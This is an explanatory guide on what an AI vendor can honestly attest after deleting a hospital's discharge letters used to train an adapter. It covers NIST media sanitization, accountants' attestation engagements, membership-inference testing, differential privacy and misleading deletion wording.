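In the United States, the usual reference on erasing storage is NIST's SP 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. The current revision (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. Its July draft defines sanitizing a device as making access to its data infeasible "for a given level of effort" and distinguishes three methods. Clearing overwrites the data with ordinary commands and stops simple attempts at recovery. Purging also defeats laboratory techniques but can leave the device usable. Destroying the device, for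 example by incineration, makes it unusable.

After erasing a device, the organisation fills in a certificate that records the manufacturer, model and serial number, the type of storage, the method and tool, how someone checked the result, and who did the work, where and when. BitRaser's *What is a Certificate of Destruction?*, a guide from a company that sells erasure software, gives nearly the same list for the final certificate. None of these fields covers what the organisation computed from the data before erasing it.

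The vendor could fill in this form accurately for the drive that held the letters. Purging the whole drive also removed any copy of the adapter on it, but did not affect the adapter on the vendor's server.

Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that unless an organisation tracks its devices from the day they arrive, its certificates show only that it sanitized particular devices, not that it sanitized all of them. They also assume that the organisation knows where its sensitive information is. A vendor that has forgotten its cache of tokenised letters can correctly complete a certificate for every drive except the one that holds the cache. The 2014 sample form asked whether anyone had backed up the data and where, but according to BitRaser the 2025 form dropped both questions.

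Many vendors train on rented servers and never learn a drive's serial number. *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, Connolly's guide from another erasure company, notes that the new revision explicitly covers cloud storage. The draft suggests that the only workable method there may be cryptographic erase, in which the organisation encrypts the data and later destroys the key. The method fails if unencrypted data reached the storage first or if a copy of the key survives elsewhere, so the vendor would have to encrypt the letters before uploading them.

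### A true statement that misleads

After deleting every copy of the letters, the vendor might write, "All customer data has been destroyed." This is true if "customer data" means only the letters, as the vendor intends. But the hospital's privacy officer wants to know whether anyone can still learn something about a patient from what the vendor holds, and will probably take the sentence to mean that nobody can. It doesn't mention the adapter, and the word "all" discourages the officer from asking. An officer who knew about the adapter might have demanded that the vendor test or delete it.

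NIST's draft guidelines give the hospital some support. The glossary defines data as "Material from which understandable information is derived", which would fit an adapter that completes a patient's telephone number. The draft also calls for organisations to leave "no re-constructible residual representation" of sensitive data on media that leave their control. The vendor could reply that these passages were written for disks, not model weights, and it would probably be right. But then it can't cite a certificate based on the same guidelines as evidence about its adapter.

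An attestation that covers only the letters is still useful. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that in some jurisdictions losing control of sensitive information counts as a data breach, even if nobody reads it. If a thief takes a drive from the vendor next year, a certificate for that drive may determine whether the hospital has to notify 5,000 patients. The certificate also names someone responsible for the erasure, and an outsider can check it against records, unlike a claim about what a model has forgotten.

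### What an outside accountant could report

The hospital may want more than the vendor's word. In accountants' terms, the vendor's signed statement is an assertion, and an attestation engagement is the work an independent accountant does on it. Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020) describes the services that American accountants offer:

| Service | Work | Result |
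|---|---|---|
| Examination | The accountant gathers enough evidence for reasonable assurance | An opinion on whether the statement is fair in all material respects |
| Review | The accountant gathers less evidence, for limited assurance | A conclusion on whether the statement needs any material change |
| Agreed-upon procedures | The accountant carries out specified steps | The findings, with no opinion or conclusion |

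An examination could cover the erasure of the letters. *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (Journal of Accountancy, 2022) lists computer security systems, measured against NIST standards, among the subjects accountants can report on. An accountant could compare the vendor's certificates with its inventory of drives and inspect the deletion records.

An examination could not cover the claim that the adapter retains nothing. PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, a standard from the US regulator that oversees company auditors, requires criteria precise enough for competent people to reach materially similar measurements. "Retains no customer data" doesn't meet that requirement if each tester chooses the attack, since two published attacks on the same WikiText adapter identified 8% and 67% of the training texts. A cheaper review would not avoid the problem, because the standard requires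 equally precise criteria for reviews.

Agreed-upon procedures suit attacks much better. If the instructions are to run a given program on 5,000 training letters and 5,000 others and report the counts, any competent tester should get about the same numbers. The accountant's template report also includes a warning that with additional procedures "other matters might have come to our attention". A report of a failed attack needs the same warning, because a different attack might succeed.

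This service is weak because the party that hires the accountant can choose the procedures. That party must confirm that they are appropriate, but the American accountants' institute's current rules don't require the report's readers to agree. A vendor could pick an old attack, or prompts that leave out admission dates, and receive an accurate report of no findings. The hospital should hire the accountant or write the procedures itself, and settle who may see the report. PCAOB's *AT Section 201* restricts such reports to the parties that agreed on the procedures, while the institute's rules allow reports for general use, which the hospital could show to patients.

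The vendor also needs its own basis for what it signs. The 2022 article describes a day-care centre that wants an accountant to confirm its compliance with regulations. Its managers have no reasonable basis for asserting compliance, so the centre can't get an assertion-based examination or a review and settles for agreed-upon procedures. A vendor with no record of which models it built from the letters would be in the same position.

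Deleting the letters too early can leave the accountant with too little evidence. Under rules described in Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*, an accountant doing a review should normally withdraw if they can't get enough evidence and think the possible errors could be serious and widespread. The changes, if adopted, would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*.

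Reports about AI systems need especially careful reading because accountants have no comprehensive framework for them. The specialists interviewed in Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* expect some engagements to cover how a company governs its AI and others what the system does. A vendor could therefore receive a favourable report on its governance even if nobody had tested its adapter.

### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

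The figures and dates in the sample sentences are invented. An annex is a list attached to the statement.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What it leaves open | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named files erased | A record of everywhere the letters went, and a certificate for each device or encryption key | Everything the vendor computed from the letters | "On 30 January we erased the files in Annex A, which held the hospital's 5,000 letters. We still hold models that we trained on them." |
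| Records excluded from future training | The exclusion list, and the source and hash of every later training file | What existing models retain, and what later versions inherit from them | "No training run since 1 October has used letters from the 500 patients in Annex B. The January adapter did use them, and it remains in service." |
| Adapter kept and tested | The attack code, prompts, comparison letters and full results | Stronger attacks, other prompts and untested versions | "We still hold the adapter. The attack in Annex C identified 215 of 5,000 training letters and wrongly flagged 5 of 5,000 others." |
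| Adapter trained with a stated ε and δ | The training code and settings, the privacy calculation and the unit of protection | The influence that ε permits, mistakes in the code, and facts that many patients share | "We trained the adapter with differential privacy, at ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001 per patient, counting every use of the letters." |
| Adapter retrained without the records | Evidence that ties the new adapter to the retained letters and to fresh starting values, and proof that the vendor destroyed the old one | Unrecorded copies of the old adapter, and mentions of the patients in other people's letters | "We trained the current adapter from the public base model on the 4,500 letters in Annex D. We destroyed the old adapter and the files we built from it, which Annex E lists." |
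| Adapter and listed descendants destroyed | A record of what came from what, deletion records, a storage search, and written confirmation from anyone else with a copy | Copies that nobody recorded, and drafts the tool has already written | "We destroyed the adapter and the files in Annex E, which we built from it. We know of no other copies." |

The ranking is approximate, because the hospital may learn more from a careful report of tests than from a guarantee as loose as ε = 8. If the whole hospital withdraws, no letters remain to retrain on, and the vendor can truthfully make either the weaker claims or the last one.

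Exclusion is easy to get wrong, even though Kota thinks companies can already guarantee it. Her version, "prospective exclusion", covers fine-tuning jobs and feedback loops as well as ordinary training runs. In the vendor's case, a feedback loop might use doctors' corrections to drafts as training examples. If a patient objects in October and a doctor corrects a draft about that patient in November, the correction brings the patient's details back into training unless the exclusion list covers it.

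The retrained adapter may still contain information about the 500 patients, because the letters left in the training data may mention them. A newborn's discharge letter describes the mother's pregnancy, and another patient's letter may mention a brother's hereditary disease. The vendor can claim only that it left out the listed letters, unless it also searched the other 4,500 for mentions of those patients.

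### Wordings the evidence does not support

Some common phrases claim more than anyone can establish:

- "The model retains no customer data." Failed attacks can't support this, and neither can an ε above zero. A vendor can make the claim about a fresh copy of a public base model that it has never trained, provided that the hospital's letters were not in the base model's own training data.
- "The data was unlearned." Readers will take this as a result, although it may mean only that the vendor ran a procedure. Guy and Boonthum-Denecke (2026), in *Forgetting by Design*, ran one on a small image classifier, asking it to forget 10%, 20% or 40% of its training images. A membership attack was right 57.6% of the time beforehand and between 57.0% and 57.8% afterwards, where guessing would score 50%. The vendor should name the procedure and give the test results.
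- "The data cannot be recovered." BitRaser describes a certificate of destruction as a guarantee that nobody can recover the data from the erased devices, even with forensic tools. Without the words "from the erased devices", a reader will apply the guarantee to the adapter as well.
- "We have destroyed all copies." The vendor can list the places it searched and add that it knows of no other copies.
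- "We trained the model with differential privacy." This means little without ε, δ and the unit of protection.
- "Independent accountants verified that the model has forgotten the data." An agreed-upon procedures report contains no such opinion, and an examination of the vendor's erased drives would not cover the model.
- "We no longer train on your data." This can be true while the vendor uses the January adapter every day.

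### The running case, worked twice

Before the vendor can write either statement, it needs a list of what came from the letters. For the history described earlier, the list looks like this:

| Month | What the vendor made | Made from | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Adapter, checkpoints and optimizer state | Base model and the hospital's letters | Vendor |
| February | Merged model | Base model and January adapter | Vendor |
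| March | Quantised model | Merged model | Vendor |
| April | Two copies of the adapter | January adapter | Contractor and second hospital |
| June | Adapter with further training | January adapter and the second hospital's letters | Vendor |
| September | 20,000 sample letters | The drafting tool | Vendor |
| September | Smaller model | The sample letters | Vendor |

Anyone can find what the letters influenced by starting at the first row and following the third column down the table. Every item depends on the January adapter.

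Suppose the vendor keeps the adapter. It erased the letters in January, so the hospital runs the tests in December with its own copies. With invented results, the statement might read:

> On 30 January we erased the hospital's 5,000 discharge letters, their tokenised copies and our sample logs from the systems in Annex A. The last backup that contained them expired on 1 May. We still hold models that we trained on the letters, and models and text that we built from those. Annex B lists every one we know of, including copies at a contractor and at a second hospital. On 9 December the hospital tested the January adapter. A membership attack correctly identified 215 of the 5,000 training letters and wrongly flagged 5 of 5,000 comparison letters from the same wards and years. The testers also entered the name, date of birth and admission dates of 1,000 patients whose letters we had used. For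 11 of them, the adapter's draft repeated at least 30 consecutive tokens that appear only in that patient's letter. The base model without the adapter repeated no such passages. The adapter therefore retains information about some patients, and other tests might find more. Nobody planted test records before training, and nobody has tested the other models in Annex B.

At eleven in 1,000, about one draft in 90 for these patients would repeat old text, though given sampling error, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 2%. With this statement, the hospital can decide whether that is acceptable for a tool that only its own doctors use. It will probably object to the copy at the second hospital, whose staff have no right to see its patients' letters.

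Suppose instead that the vendor destroys the adapter. The opening paragraph stays the same, and the rest becomes:

> Between 10 and 18 December we deleted the January adapter, its checkpoints and optimizer state, and everything else in Annex B that we held. Backups of our own systems will contain some of these files until 18 March, and we will confirm in writing when the backups have expired. The contractor and the second hospital told us in writing on 15 December that they had deleted their copies, but we have not inspected their systems. We searched the systems in Annex C. Every model file that remains there either matches the published hash of a public model or has a training record that includes neither the hospital's letters nor anything in Annex B. The second hospital now uses an adapter that we trained from the public base model on its letters alone. We know of no other copies, but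 our search would not have found a copy that someone made without recording it and stored elsewhere.

This statement is stronger and needs no attack results, because the vendor says it no longer has the adapter. But the second hospital's staff used the adapter for months between January and December, and any draft that repeated a stranger's details may still be in that hospital's records. If the hospital wants to know how likely that is, it has to test the adapter before the vendor deletes it.

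### The order of work

A vendor that signs a statement at the end of a contract often finds that it needed to do something before the contract began. An order that keeps every claim in the table available is:

1. Agree which claim the vendor will make when the contract ends. Differential privacy is possible only if the vendor chooses it before training.
2. Record the hash of the exact training file, and start the list of what the vendor makes from it. Add each merge, copy and further run on the day it happens.
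3. Have the hospital plant invented patients in the letters and keep the answers to itself.
4. Train the adapter, and save the settings and the training log.
5. Test every version that the vendor means to keep, or retrain without the patients who have objected, while the letters still exist.
6. Decide whether to keep the adapter, and if not, destroy it along with its descendants.
7. Erase the letters, the tokenised copies, the logs and the keys, and wait for the backups to expire.
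8. Sign the statement.

Steps 5 and 6 may delay the erasure by only a few days if the adapter trains in hours. A vendor that erases the letters first has to borrow them back from the hospital, and each new copy needs its own certificate.

The hospital can still test the adapter with planted patients years after the erasure, without any real patient's letter. Suppose it runs the earlier record-number test with 40 invented patients. If the adapter retained nothing, the hospital would expect 0.4 of the 40 planted numbers to rank among the 100 most likely on their lists of 10,000. The probability of 7 or more doing so by chance would be less than one in a million.

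### Keeping a sealed copy for later audits

Planted numbers show whether the adapter retained those numbers, but not directly whether it retained anything about a particular patient. An auditor needs the real letters to test that, and may need them again later because the best attack in two years will probably be stronger than today's. One solution is to keep an encrypted copy of the letters and open it only for an audit.

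Storing a sealed copy costs almost nothing, but it keeps 5,000 medical records readable for as long as someone can get hold of the key. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise that backed-up or escrowed copies of data and keys need a sanitization policy of their own, so the vendor still has to destroy the sealed copy and certify that it has done so. Until then, a statement that the vendor has destroyed the letters is false unless it mentions the sealed copy. An accurate version would be: "One encrypted copy remains with the company named in Annex F. The hospital holds the only key and will destroy it by 31 December next year."

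Because the copy and the key are held separately, neither party can read the letters alone, and destroying the key makes the copy unreadable. In the running case, the hospital doesn't need an outside company because it already holds the originals. But it should save the exact training file, since a vendor may cut long letters short or reformat letters. The vendor can keep the file's hash, which would later prove that the hospital had supplied the same file. The vendor should not keep a separate hash for each short item, such as a telephone number, because anyone could hash every possible number and look for the match.

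A sealed copy of the letters makes sense only while there is something to audit. If the vendor has destroyed the adapter and its descendants, the letters have little use as evidence, though they would help to test a stray model file. Sealing a copy of the old adapter is harder to defend, because the vendor promised to destroy that file. An auditor may want to check that a new adapter differs from the old one, but can do so before the vendor destroys the old one.

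### The objection that detail invites liability

A vendor's lawyer may instead advise a single broad sentence and no tests as the safest course. An opponent could later disprove any date or count in a detailed statement. Reporting that 11 drafts repeated patients' text also gives the hospital evidence for a claim, and a vendor that has found leakage can't say afterwards that it didn't know.

A vendor that states "All customer data has been destroyed" takes a greater risk than one that lists the files it deleted. One forgotten checkpoint with a readable log beside it would make the broad statement false even on the vendor's own reading, while the list would still be accurate about the files it names. The vendor would also have to defend its broad wording to a regulator or court that knew the adapter existed, and the FTC has already treated a broken promise to delete photos as deception. Admitting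 limits makes a statement harder to falsify. For example, "We have not inspected their systems" remains true even if the contractor kept a copy.

The lawyer is right that a written finding of leakage is evidence against the vendor, so a vendor that expects to be punished for testing has a reason to avoid it. Such a vendor can make the narrowest claim in the table, as long as it adds that it still holds the adapter and has not tested it. Many hospitals would take that as a reason to ask the vendor to destroy the adapter, so the vendor may be better off with a test result.

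The contract can also reduce the incentive to avoid testing. Before training, the hospital and the vendor can agree on the attacks, the prompts, the wording of the statement and what each result will lead to. They might agree that the vendor will destroy the adapter if more than 2 in 1,000 drafts repeat a patient's text, and that the hospital will not treat a timely, accurate report of that result as a breach in itself. Such a clause would not bind patients or regulators, who could still act on the leak.
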